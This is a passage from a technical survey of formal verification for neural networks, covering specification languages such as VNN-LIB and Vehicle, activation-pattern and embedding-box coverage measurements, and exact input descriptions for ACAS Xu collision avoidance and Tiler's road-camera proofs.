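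Proposers also worked around the format's limits by changing their networks. The LinearizeNN specifications relate the network's output to its input, so the proposers added a connection that copies the input to the output. The power-grid benchmark needs sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so its proposers built them into the network.

Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query, several inputs and outputs per network, and conditions on values inside a network. Users can also mark two networks in a query as identical, which lets the verifier reuse work between them. This helps when checking monotonicity, which involves comparing the same network's outputs on two inputs. Each query specifies a number type, and the type "real" explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding. Roy and colleagues used Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs, to check the standard's definitions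 for consistency.

The two papers disagree about whether version 1.0 could express linear constraints such as x1 + x2 = 1. Ladner and colleagues write that it could not, whereas Roy and colleagues write that both versions offer the same arithmetic. Without an official grammar, the answer may have depended on the tool. A format or tool without such constraints could not exactly describe even the two-pixel camera's real inputs.

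VNN-LIB 2.0 is still a low-level language. Its conditions combine individual input and output values with addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparisons, joined by "and" and "or". Cordeiro and colleagues complain that a robustness requirement that takes one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, because every pixel needs its own limits. The new version doesn't solve this problem, because it still refers to pixels one at a time.

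### Writing requirements in human terms

Vehicle and CAISAR are higher-level specification languages than VNN-LIB. A user writes a requirement once, and a compiler turns it into queries for a verifier. CAISAR can send one specification to many verifiers. Vehicle connects to fewer tools, but it lets users write requirements in units such as metres and specify how values in those units are converted into the network's inputs.

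Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, illustrate this with a car that a network steers along a straight road in a crosswind. The road is 6 metres wide, the sensor that measures the car's sideways position is off by at most 0.25 metres, and the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step. If r is the current sensor reading, p the previous one and c the network's correction to the car's sideways velocity, the requirement is

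if |r| ≤ 3.25 and |p| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2r − p| < 1.25.

The limit of 3.25 makes sense to an engineer because a car on the road is at most 3 metres from the centre, and the sensor can add another 0.25.

The network, however, receives numbers between 0 and 1, with −4 metres mapped to 0 and 4 metres to 1. A reading of 3.25 metres becomes (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625, and −3.25 becomes 0.09375. Vehicle rewrites the whole requirement in these terms. If x0 and x1 are the rescaled readings, then 2r − p equals 16x0 − 8x1 − 4. A counterexample must therefore satisfy either

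16x0 − 8x1 + c ≤ 2.75 or 16x0 − 8x1 + c ≥ 5.25,

with both inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Vehicle sends the two cases to a verifier as separate queries. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

This is how the language deals with the embedding gap. Without the language, somebody has to translate the requirement by hand, and a mistake would produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Daggitt and colleagues also used Agda to prove that any controller meeting the requirement keeps the car on the road. Together with the verifier's result that the network meets the requirement, this proves that the car stays on the road in their simplified model of the car and the wind.

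Vehicle doesn't expand what the underlying verifier can check. For example, it rejects requirements with non-linear conditions and explains which part caused the problem. Daggitt and colleagues say the method does not yet apply easily to language and computer vision, which "defy clearly defined correctness criteria".

### Why a better language does not supply the real inputs

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that specifications should cover only the real inputs, although these have no precise definition. They criticize VNN-LIB 1.0 for not doing this, listing the problem under missing links to datasets. Specifications usually approximate the real inputs with norm balls around the training examples, but a training set can contain hundreds of millions of items, too many to copy into a specification. Vehicle and CAISAR instead let the user name a dataset file, and the compiler reads the examples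 from it.

Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that the two languages solve the problems listed in their paper, but this overstates how well they solve the problem of specifying which inputs matter. Naming a file makes it practical to state robustness around a million images, but the resulting input set X is still a million norm balls.

Their own example for handwritten digits shows the difficulty. The Vehicle version defines a condition, `validImage`, that requires every pixel to lie between 0 and 1, which random noise can also satisfy. The language would accept a stricter definition, but somebody would have to know what to write. In the car example, the limits came from the width of the road and the accuracy of the sensor, but no comparable measurements determine which arrays of pixels are photographs of handwritten digits.

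The newer languages can refer to a learned model in place of the missing definition. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows several networks in one query, so a user could declare a generator alongside a classifier and require the classifier's input to equal the generator's output. The query would have a precise meaning, but the generator's training would determine which images the query covers.

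## How many unseen inputs fall inside verified regions

To find out how many future inputs a verifier's proofs will cover, researchers collect valid inputs that played no part in defining the regions and count how many fall inside. The verifier's success rate doesn't measure this. For norm balls around handwritten digits, the count is zero. Other kinds of region contain nearly all unseen digits, or almost half of a large set of reworded sentences, but both percentages overstate what the proofs guarantee.

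### Norm balls around handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 10,000 reserved for testing. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) compares a test image of a 1 with the closest training image of a 1. The distance between them is 0.5294, so at least one pixel differs by 135 of the 255 brightness steps. But the network labels another image, 0.2 from the same training image, as an 8. A verifier can therefore prove robustness only for balls of radius less than 0.2 around the training image, and the test image is more than twice that far away.

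Images of the same digit are far apart because this distance depends only on the pixel that differs most. Shifting a handwritten digit slightly to the left changes some pixels from black to white, so the distance is close to 1, although a person would hardly notice the shift. Geng and colleagues compared all pairs of MNIST images with the same label and found that even the closest pairs were much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. In their 2024 paper on minimal specifications, they report that balls of radius 0.2 contain no MNIST test images.

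A better verifier would not solve this problem. The ball needs a radius of at least 0.5294 to include the test image of the 1, and a ball that large also includes the uniformly grey image. A network robust on balls of this size around both a 1 and a 7 would have to label the grey image as both digits.

Most image benchmarks in the competition instead put the ball around the test image itself. The proof then covers that image, but only after someone has collected and labelled it.

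### Describing inputs by which neurons they activate

In 2023, Geng and colleagues proposed replacing distance with activation patterns, which specify which neurons must be on and which must be off. A ReLU neuron is on if the number it receives is positive. Two pictures of the digit 1 can turn on mostly the same neurons even if their pixels differ greatly.

The network for the two-pixel camera has two such neurons. One is on when x1 is above 0.4, the other when x2 is above 0.6. Every real picture with x1 of at least 0.7 turns the first neuron on and leaves the second off. The pattern (on, off) holds in the rectangle where x1 is above 0.4 and x2 is at most 0.6. There, N = x1 − 0.4, which is above 0, so the network passes. The rectangle contains all the real pictures with x1 of at least 0.7, whereas the ball of radius 0.05 contained only a third of them. It excludes the triangle of spurious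 counterexamples, where x2 is at least 0.9. It contains some pictures that the camera can't take, such as (0.9, 0.5), but the network passes on those too.

Larger networks need a procedure for finding patterns. Geng and colleagues run all training images of a class through the network and count how often each neuron is on. A threshold δ sets how much disagreement they tolerate:

- A neuron that is on for at least a share δ of the images must be on.
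- A neuron that is on for at most a share 1 − δ must be off.
- All other neurons are unconstrained.

In one example, a network with six neurons sorts 20 points into two classes. For the ten points in the green class, five neurons each have the same state for every point, while the sixth is off for eight points and on for two. With δ = 1, the pattern leaves the sixth neuron unconstrained, so all ten points match. With δ = 0.8, the pattern requires that neuron to be off, so two of the ten points don't match. Lowering δ therefore adds conditions and makes the region smaller.

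The verifier then tries to prove that every input matching the pattern for a 1 gets the label 1. This claim covers all possible arrays of pixels and uses no reference image. The verifier also checks that no input can match the patterns of two different digits. Existing verifiers can handle both queries. An exact verifier normally has to consider each undecided neuron both on and off, but a pattern fixes many of these neurons in advance, which makes verification easier.

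The threshold has a large effect on coverage, as the results for the digit 1 show:

| δ | Test images of a 1 that match (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that match | Does every matching input get the label 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 | No |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 | Yes |

With δ = 1, the verifier found matching images that the network labels 0, 2, 8 or 9. With δ = 0.99, it proved the claim, which therefore also holds for the last two rows because their patterns are stricter. Geng and colleagues believe this was the first time anyone had formally verified a significant fraction of unseen test images.

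At δ = 0.99, the ten patterns together match 7,815 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, or 78%, and coverage for the digit 8 is 71%. The 84% reported for MNIST in the abstract applies only to the digit 1, which has the highest coverage.

The method worked less well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. With δ = 1 there was no pattern, so Geng and colleagues used lower thresholds and combined the patterns with norm balls. At a radius of 0.12 and δ = 0.9, they verified three of seven photographs, and each proof excluded only one wrong label. Geng and colleagues did not count how many unseen photographs the regions contain.

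### Finding minimal patterns

A pattern obtained by counting includes many neurons that the proof does not need. Geng and colleagues (2024) remove these one at a time. They free a neuron, so that it may be on or off, and run the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the neuron stays free. If the proof fails or takes more than five minutes, they restore the condition on that neuron. The final pattern is minimal in the sense that the verifier could not confirm the claim with any further neuron freed. Several minimal patterns can exist, and the procedure may not find the one with the fewest neurons.

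For the digit 1, this reduced the pattern from 745 neurons to 491 and raised the share of matching test images from 70% to 98.6%. Final coverage for the digits 0 and 4 was also about 98%. The initial 70% is lower than the 84% in the 2023 paper, although both papers use δ = 0.99 and networks of the same design. The later paper does not explain the difference.

The procedure called the verifier 745 times for the digit 1, once for every neuron in the original pattern. Geng and colleagues also tried two shortcuts. The first freed randomly chosen groups of neurons, which took 27 calls and produced a pattern that matched 93.7% of the test images. The second used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the network err. If a neuron's state in an adversarial example differs from its state in the pattern, that neuron may be excluding the example from the region, so the method keeps it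 in the pattern. This took 18 calls and produced a pattern that matched 85.5% of the test images.

They also estimate that minimal patterns enlarge the regions by factors of a million to a billion. Those factors are a poor measure of usefulness because nearly all the added volume is probably noise. The share of test images that fall inside the regions is a better measure.

Verification becomes impractical for larger networks. Geng and colleagues mined patterns from 8,192 neurons of the image classifier VGG-19 for five kinds of object. The patterns matched between 29% and 40% of the test photographs, but no verifier could prove anything about them. The researchers instead made 100 adversarial versions of each matching photograph, none of which matched the pattern. This is encouraging, but an attacker who knew the pattern could search for images that match it, which is a harder test.

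### Coverage in the collision-avoidance example

Geng and colleagues illustrate the benefit of patterns with ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. They consider a head-on encounter and measure how much of the region for the advice "weak left" each kind of specification covers:

| Specification | Share of the region covered |
|---|---|
| Norm balls around three reference points | 4.23% |
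| A separate pattern for each of the three points | 7.64% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern after removing unnecessary neurons | 32.43% |

The 4.23% and 32.43% figures are not directly comparable, because the norm balls use three reference points while the last two patterns use data from the whole region. With the same three points, patterns cover 10.61%. More reference points would also have increased the norm balls' coverage, and with so few inputs an engineer could use many. Even the best pattern leaves out about two-thirds of a region that its designers already knew in full.

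### When the network's own behaviour defines X

A norm ball is centred on an image that a person has labelled. A region defined by an activation pattern relies instead on a record of how the network responds to images of a class, so the network being verified helps define the inputs on which it is verified.

A faulty network for the two-pixel camera shows what can go wrong. Let

M(x) = relu(x1 − 0.8) − relu(x2 − 0.6),

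and suppose that M should be above 0 for every real picture with x1 of at least 0.7. It isn't, because M is 0 when x1 is between 0.7 and 0.8. Now mine a pattern from real pictures spread evenly between x1 = 0.7 and x1 = 1. The first neuron is on for two-thirds of them and the second is always off, so δ = 0.6 gives the pattern (on, off). In the region it describes, x1 is above 0.8 and M = x1 − 0.8, so the verifier reports a proof. All the pictures on which the network fails are outside X. A norm ball around (0.75, 0.25) would have exposed the fault immediately.

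In this example, the coverage is a warning sign, because a third of the real pictures don't match the pattern. But high coverage doesn't guarantee that a theorem is meaningful. Let X be the set of all inputs that the network labels 1. The claim that the network labels every input in X as 1 is true by definition. X contains every test image of a 1 that the network classifies correctly, so an accurate network would get nearly perfect coverage from an empty theorem. Activation patterns are stricter than this, but a minimal pattern that matches 98.6% of the test images may not be much stricter.

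The number of matching inputs from the wrong class also matters. If the verifier has proved that every match gets the label 4, the network will mislabel any picture of a 9 that matches. At δ = 0.99, 24 test images match the pattern of a digit other than their own, compared with 208 at δ = 1. The 2024 paper doesn't report this number for minimal patterns, although freeing neurons can only add such matches.

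Geng and colleagues do not answer the objection directly. They say the dependence on the network is intentional, because writing a proper pixel-level specification by hand is "no easier than directly programming a solution". But they make three points that bear on the objection.

They suggest combining a pattern with a norm ball, so that X contains only matching inputs close to a labelled image. They tried this on seven digits from the 2021 competition for which the network was known to fail within the original ball. With δ = 0.99, they proved six of the seven cases at a radius of 0.3. The network still misclassifies the same inputs as before, but the proofs succeed because those inputs don't match the pattern. Adding the ball also makes it hard again for X to include unseen images.

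They also explain that if a counterexample looks like a real digit, it shows a fault in the network, and if it is "garbage", it can be used to make the pattern stricter. This is reasonable, but a person has to sort the counterexamples, and nobody looks at images that match the pattern and get the expected label.

Finally, they show test images that match the wrong digit's pattern and argue that several are mislabelled. Some handwritten digits are ambiguous, but this defence also depends on people examining individual images, so human judgement remains the standard for checking the patterns.

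The theorem is still useful when a new image matches the pattern, because the user then knows that small changes cannot alter the label as long as the image still matches. The theorem doesn't prove that the label is correct.

### Why sentences are different

Nearly every point in a small ball around a photograph is still a recognisable picture, but this isn't true of sentences. A classifier receives each sentence as an embedding, a list of numbers, and most points in the embedding space correspond to no sentence. There is no sentence halfway between "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a person?", for example. A verifier may therefore prove robustness on a region that contains only the sentence used to construct it.

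A verified region can also include sentences that differ in meaning from the original. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, study a classifier that must recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, because proposed laws would require chatbots to answer truthfully. They asked a language model to reword one such question, "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result, "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", is no longer a question about the chatbot's identity. If its embedding falls inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly treat it as one.

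People can inspect a counterexample image by displaying its pixels, but there is no general way to turn an arbitrary embedding back into a sentence, so it is hard to find out which sentences a region contains. Casadio and colleagues instead generate many sentences, compute their embeddings and count how many fall inside the region.

### Boxes built from reworded sentences

Casadio and colleagues used two datasets, one with 3,400 training questions about whether the speaker is a robot and another with 989 medical queries. Each dataset also contains other sentences, which the classifier must distinguish from these questions or queries. The classifier is a small network that takes 30 numbers per sentence as input and classifies about 94% of test sentences correctly on each dataset.

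They compared several ways of constructing regions. The simplest is a cube around each sentence, which is a norm ball. Another, also used in the safeNLP benchmark, is the smallest box around a sentence and its automatically reworded versions. To reword the robot questions, they changed words, for example by deleting one or altering a verb's tense. To reword the medical queries, they used Polyjuice, a program that rewrites whole sentences. They also rotated the axes to follow the directions in which the sentences vary most, which makes the boxes fit more tightly.

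To measure coverage, they generated 144,500 variants of the robot questions and 11,209 of the medical queries. The table compares the share of regions that the verifier ERAN could prove with the share of variants that the regions contain:

| Region | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: covered | Medical queries: proved | Medical queries: covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes with sides of 0.01 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
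| Cubes with sides of 0.1 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around reworded sentences | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One large box around the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but nearly useless. In the medical dataset, they contain only ten of the 11,209 variants. The large box contains the most variants, but the verifier could not prove anything about it.

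For the robot questions, boxes around reworded sentences cover more variants than cubes with sides of 0.1 and are easier to verify, even though each box has about the same volume as one of the cubes. A region's shape and position therefore matter as well as its size. Together, the boxes contain nearly half of the variants but take up only about 6 × 10^−23 of the volume of a box around the whole training set.

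Better tools and training increase the share of boxes proved. Marabou, a verifier that can give exact answers, proved 11.69% of the boxes for robot questions and 61.57% of those for medical queries. Casadio and colleagues then trained new networks on the most difficult points they could find inside the boxes. Marabou proved 45.12% and 82.24% of the boxes for these networks, while test accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Adding reworded sentences to the training data instead was less effective, and for the medical queries it reduced the share proved from 61.57% to 38.22%.

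Other shapes, such as zonotopes, could improve the results further. A zonotope is formed by adding line segments in different directions, so it can follow slanted groups of points more closely than a box. The verifier CORA verified 55.73% of the medical regions when they were zonotopes and 29.10% when they were boxes. But α,β-CROWN, which works with boxes, verified 88.41%, so the choice of verifier currently matters more than this change of shape.

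### How to read the coverage figures for text

The 47.67% coverage for robot questions includes variants in boxes on which verification failed. If the variants were spread evenly across proved and unproved boxes, the proofs for the specially trained network would cover about a fifth of them. The true figure could be higher or lower, because a variant may fall in several boxes and some boxes may contain many more variants than others.

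The variants also favour the boxes built from reworded sentences, because Casadio and colleagues generated the variants from the same training sentences and included the types of rewording used to build the boxes. A question a user phrases from scratch could easily lie further away. The figures therefore measure how well the regions cover small modifications of known questions, which is a narrower task than covering the many ways people ask whether they are talking to a machine.

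Deleting a word can change a sentence's meaning, so some variants may not mean the same thing as the original. If so, covering more variants is not always an improvement.

To keep out sentences of the wrong class, Casadio and colleagues shrink the large box. For each unwanted sentence inside it, they move one side just far enough to exclude that sentence, choosing the side that removes the fewest wanted ones. This works only for unwanted sentences they already have. They call the inclusion of a sentence with the wrong meaning an embedding error and propose reporting how often it happens alongside the shares proved and covered.

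The verification competition already uses the same approach. In *ANTONIO*, Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) describe a software library that builds regions for text classifiers and passes them to verifiers. They hoped it would make language problems easier to include in competitions. The competition's safeNLP benchmark doesn't measure how many unseen sentences its boxes contain. A benchmark made of the smallest cubes would produce more proofs, but Casadio and colleagues describe such results as "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless".

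## Systems whose inputs can be described exactly

For some networks, engineers can write down the input set X in full, so the proof covers every real input. The inputs may be a few measured quantities with known ranges, or the pictures that a simple camera takes of a simple scene. The engineers usually know the correct outputs too, and in most cases they use a network because it is smaller or faster than a method that already works.

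### A lookup table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu tells a drone whether to turn away from another aircraft, the intruder. It issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven quantities:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder, from 0 to 60,760 feet (18.5 km)
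- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the drone's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's heading
- v_own, the drone's speed, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed, from 0 to 1,200 feet per second
- τ, the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude
- the previous advisory

The developers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories, so each network takes only the first five quantities as inputs. The two angles can have any value, and *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) takes the ranges of the other three inputs from the networks' training data. X is then a five-dimensional box, and nearly every point in it describes an encounter that could happen.

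The correct advisories come from a table that predates the networks. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the designers used dynamic programming, an optimisation method, to score each advisory at every point on a fine grid of encounters. In flight, the system looks up the nearest grid point and issues the advisory with the best score. The full table is hundreds of gigabytes. A thinned-out version still has 600 million scores and needs over 2 GB. Older certified aircraft computers would need something smaller than about 120 MB. Newer hardware could hold 2 GB, but certifying it is slow and expensive.

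A network that approximates the scores needs only 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size. The circularity argument fits this case well, because the network was originally meant to save memory, and anyone with room for the table could install that instead.

The first network, a single large one, saved memory but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues solved this by training the 45 small networks, of which only one runs at a time. Together they take up about as much memory as the large network, and they produce an advisory slightly faster than the table.

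The compression also changes some of the answers. The large network's advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of the grid points. In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of small networks had about 25% more near collisions than the table. After changes to the training, the networks' rate was 1.451 per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.472 for the table. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but Julian and colleagues suggest that a network might outperform the table because it varies smoothly between grid points, while the table jumps from one to the next. If they are right, the table is a slightly imperfect specification, and a network that matched it everywhere would lose this advantage.

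### Checking the networks between the grid points

Comparing a network with the table at every grid point does not show what the network does between those points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) therefore specifies ten properties that should hold over whole ranges of encounters. Properties 3 and 4, for example, require that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. The paper's verifier proved both properties for 42 networks.

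Other properties were harder to prove or turned out to be false. Property 1 limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier proved it on 41 networks in four and a half days total and ran out of time on the other four. Property 8 requires the network to output either weak left or "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left. The verifier found a counterexample on which the network's output differed from the table's, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

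Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 networks, but the developers later decided this was acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating the previous advisory. Here X was exact and the verifier was right, but the property did not match what the engineers wanted.

These checks are now routine. The 2026 competition allowed just under two minutes for each of the 186 combinations of property and network, and the winning tool decided at least 185 of them.

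Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, added an eleventh property, which shows what such a specification looks like in full:

if v_int ≤ v_own, 8,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000, −3.1416 ≤ θ ≤ −3.1316 and −0.06 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.06, then the advisory is "clear of conflict".

The angles are in radians, so θ near −π means the intruder is directly behind, and ψ near 0 means it is flying in almost the same direction. Since it is no faster than the drone, it cannot catch up while both fly straight. Every term refers to something a sensor measures, and an engineer can read the property and judge whether it is reasonable. The last three conditions on the inputs form a box. The first condition compares two inputs, which cuts the box diagonally. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this because the comparison is linear.

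The range for θ is only 0.57 degrees wide, so the property does not cover a slower intruder one degree off the drone's tail. X is described exactly, but it contains only a small fraction of the encounters in which one aircraft follows another.

### An exact alternative to the networks

Boniol and colleagues also question whether ACAS Xu needs networks. They compressed the table with binary decision diagrams, which work like flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about the input's binary digits. When two branches are identical, the diagram stores only one. This saves a lot of space because large groups of neighbouring encounters have the same advisory.

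They used a version of the table with about 90 million encounters for each of the five previous advisories. The results below are for one previous advisory, with times measured on a desktop computer:

| | Memory | Average time per advisory | Agreement with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 944 MB | 123 microseconds | exact |
| Neural networks | 0.5 MB | 1.6 microseconds | 92–99% where no turn is needed, 57–70% where a turn is needed |
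| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | 0.5 microseconds | exact |

The networks agree with the table least often when the drone has to turn, which is when the advisory matters most. Julian and colleagues had reported agreement of 90–94% on turns for their large network. Boniol and colleagues tested five of the 45 small networks and do not explain the difference. The timings depend on the implementation, since Julian and colleagues found the small networks and the table about equally fast.

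The diagrams are a few times larger than the networks but still far below 120 MB, and they make no errors. They are the better choice if the only aim is to store the table's advisories in little memory, and using them leaves no network to verify.

However, the diagrams store only the best advisory for each encounter, while the table and the networks give scores for all five. Julian and colleagues explain what the scores are for. Sensors are imperfect, so the system considers several possible encounters and chooses the advisory with the best weighted total score:

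best advisory = the a with the largest value of b₁Q(s₁, a) + b₂Q(s₂, a) + …

Here s₁, s₂, … are the possible encounters, b₁, b₂, … are their weights, and Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in encounter s. The system can also add scores when there are several intruders. Both calculations need the scores, which a diagram of only the winning advisories doesn't contain. The networks are therefore still useful as a compact store of scores, although the ten properties mostly concern the advisory for a single encounter.

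Because the diagrams reproduce the table exactly, Boniol and colleagues could also check the properties on the table itself. They intersected the diagram with the set of encounters that would violate a property; if the intersection is empty, the property holds. Properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 each failed for at least two of the five previous advisories, and they confirmed the counterexamples by looking them up in the table. Property 7, for example, rules out strong turns when the vertical separation is large, but the table sometimes recommends one after a weak turn.

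These failures show that people can write plausible requirements that the reference solution does not meet. Most networks have no reference solution, so such a mistake would be harder to notice. The failures do not necessarily mean that the table is unsafe or that the earlier proofs were wrong. *Reluplex* checked properties 5 and 7 on one network each, and on the tables both hold when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". Properties 1 and 2 refer to scores, which the diagrams do not store, so Boniol and colleagues must have checked a modified version.

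### From single advisories to collisions

The ten properties concern one advisory at a time, but ACAS Xu is meant to prevent collisions over a whole encounter. Bak and Tran tried to prove that it does. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the drone obeys every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

They first round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and one can find out what it does by running it on each. The proof works backwards from a collision:

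1. Take all states in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and divide them into about 1.27 million groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier under each possible advisory.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states and keep the ones where the network would have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart.

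If the search always runs out of earlier states, no encounter that begins out of range can end in a collision. If it reaches a state beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a collision course for the rounded system. Bak and Tran then replay that course without rounding.

The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, the drone flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The drone starts turning as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the two aircraft still pass only 309 feet apart. A longer range might prevent this. In another case, the drone has already cleared the intruder's path when the system turns it back, and the aircraft come within 254 feet of each other.

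Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions in every 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, and about one in every 20 million when the altitude difference was changing.

Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes. The proof does not cover the original networks without rounding, but a manufacturer could install the rounding step with them. They observe that the system then "behaves like a large lookup table", which the network stores compactly. The proof method works for any type of network because it only requires running the network.

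They did not run the same search on the original table, so it is unclear which collisions come from the compression and which from the policy that the designers computed. In either case, describing X exactly and proving sensible properties of single advisories was not enough to make the system safe.

### Database indexes and power grids

Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition also replace exact methods with networks, in these cases to save time. A database index finds the position of a record from its key, such as a customer number. If the records are in order, a program can find any of a million records with about 20 comparisons by repeatedly halving the range it has to search. A learned index is a network that predicts the position from the key. Its input is a single number, and the database contains the correct positions.

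A database must return the right record, so the program has to search near the guessed position. If a verifier has proved that the guess is never off by more than 100 positions, the program needs to search only 201 positions, which takes at most eight comparisons. Ladner and colleagues describe the specification as a list of paired ranges, where every key in an input range must lead to a position in the matching output range. The proof applies to the database as it was when the list was written, and adding records can shift the correct positions.

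The same benchmark includes networks that estimate how many records a query will return. Running the query would give the exact number, but the database needs an estimate beforehand to decide how to run it. Some of the specifications for these networks require only monotonicity.

The power-grid benchmark concerns a calculation that grid operators use to choose how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. Conventional solvers can do this, but a network is faster. The specification contains four physical requirements:

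- The power flowing into and out of each junction must balance.
- Each transmission line must stay within its limits.
- Each generator must stay within its limits.
- The voltages must stay within their limits.

The network may violate them only up to a set tolerance. The specification is partial because none of the four requires the solution to be cheap.

An operator can also check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equations, and run the slower solver if the check fails. A proof would mainly guarantee that the check rarely fails. To do so, it would have to cover the range of demand that occurs in practice, not just small changes to individual demand patterns.

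### Describing images through the scenes that produce them

Camera images have no such list of measured quantities, but the scene that produces an image may have one. Girard-Satabin and colleagues use this in CAMUS, their method for verifying networks that process simulated images. The formula they want to prove is

for every scene s in S, Φ(s, f(g(s))).

Here g is the simulator, f is the network, and Φ relates the scene to the network's output.

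Proving the formula requires giving the verifier both f and g. Girard-Satabin and colleagues provide an open-source program that translates trained networks into standard logical formulas. They apply the method to a toy version of a self-driving car's vision system and prove that the system never misses the relevant information in its images.

Unlike testing in a simulator, a proof over S doesn't require anyone to think of the dangerous scenes. In one fatal accident, a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. A tester might try white trucks and bright skies separately but never together. A proof over S covers the combination, provided that the simulator has settings for both and renders them realistically.

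The method is practical only if a verifier can handle g. Networks are easy to translate because they consist of simple arithmetic without loops. A commercial driving simulator is a much larger and more complicated program, so the published proofs use simple scenes.

### Tiler: a proof for every view of a simple road

Yang and Rinard applied a program called Tiler to their road example. The road is straight and flat, with a centre line and two side lines under a black sky. A camera about a metre above the road takes greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. Its sideways offset can vary by 80 units of about 5 cm each, and its viewing angle by 120 degrees. The network has to estimate the offset and angle from the image. Tiler computes an upper limit on the network's error in five steps.

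The first step is to divide the camera positions into 960,000 cells, each spanning 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees. The images the camera can take from one cell form a "tile" in the space of images.

The second step is to write down the bounds on the correct answers for each cell, which are just the cell's edges. If a cell contains the offsets from 10.0 to 10.1, the correct offset for every image in its tile lies between those numbers.

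In step 3, Tiler finds a box of pixel values that contains the tile. For each pixel, it follows the line of sight from the camera to the road. As the camera moves within the cell, the point where this line meets the road sweeps over a small area. The brightest and darkest points in that area give the upper and lower limits for the pixel. These points are easy to find because the brightness of the road changes only from side to side.

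The box also contains images that the camera cannot take. For the two-pixel camera, the images with x1 between 0.7 and 0.8 lie on a short diagonal line. The smallest box around them also contains (0.8, 0.3), where the pixels add up to 1.1. The error limit still holds for real images, but it may be higher than necessary.

**Step 4** is to calculate the network's smallest and largest outputs over the box. The network has two outputs, the offset and the angle, so each cell requires four optimisation problems. Solving all 3.84 million problems took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or roughly half a second of processor time each.

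**Step 5.** Compare the outputs with the correct answers. If the correct answer lies between l and u, and the network's output lies between l′ and u′, the error is at most

max(u′ − l, u − l′).

Suppose the network's output for the cell from 10.0 to 10.1 lies between 9.8 and 10.6. The error is then at most 10.6 − 10.0 = 0.6. The formula would give a limit of 0.1 even for a perfect network, because it compares opposite ends of the two ranges.

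Over all cells, the largest error limits were 12.66 units for the offset, or about 63 cm on a range of 4 metres, and 7.13 degrees for the angle. For 99% of the camera positions, the offset limit was below 2.65 units, about 13 cm. Yang and Rinard also tested the network on a grid of positions within the cells and found actual errors of up to 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees. The worst offset error therefore lies between 9.12 and 12.66 units, so most of the 12.66 is due to the network's errors and not to imprecise verification.

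Unlike the robustness proofs for photographs, this result covers every image that the camera can take in this scene, and it bounds the network's error. But the scene contains no shadows, other vehicles or worn paint, so the proof does not cover images with any of these.

### How the number of tiles grows

Yang and Rinard expect the method to work for other problems with few parameters and a camera that one can model precisely. Each new parameter multiplies the number of cells. Suppose that we add the height of the sun, the wear of the paint and the distance to a car ahead, and divide each into 100 steps. The number of cells becomes

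960,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 9.6 × 10^11,

and the number of optimisation problems is four times that. At the same speed, the calculation would take 15 million hours on 40 processors, or about 1,700 years. If today's verifiers and hardware were a thousand times faster, it would still take about 20 months, for a scene with only five parameters.

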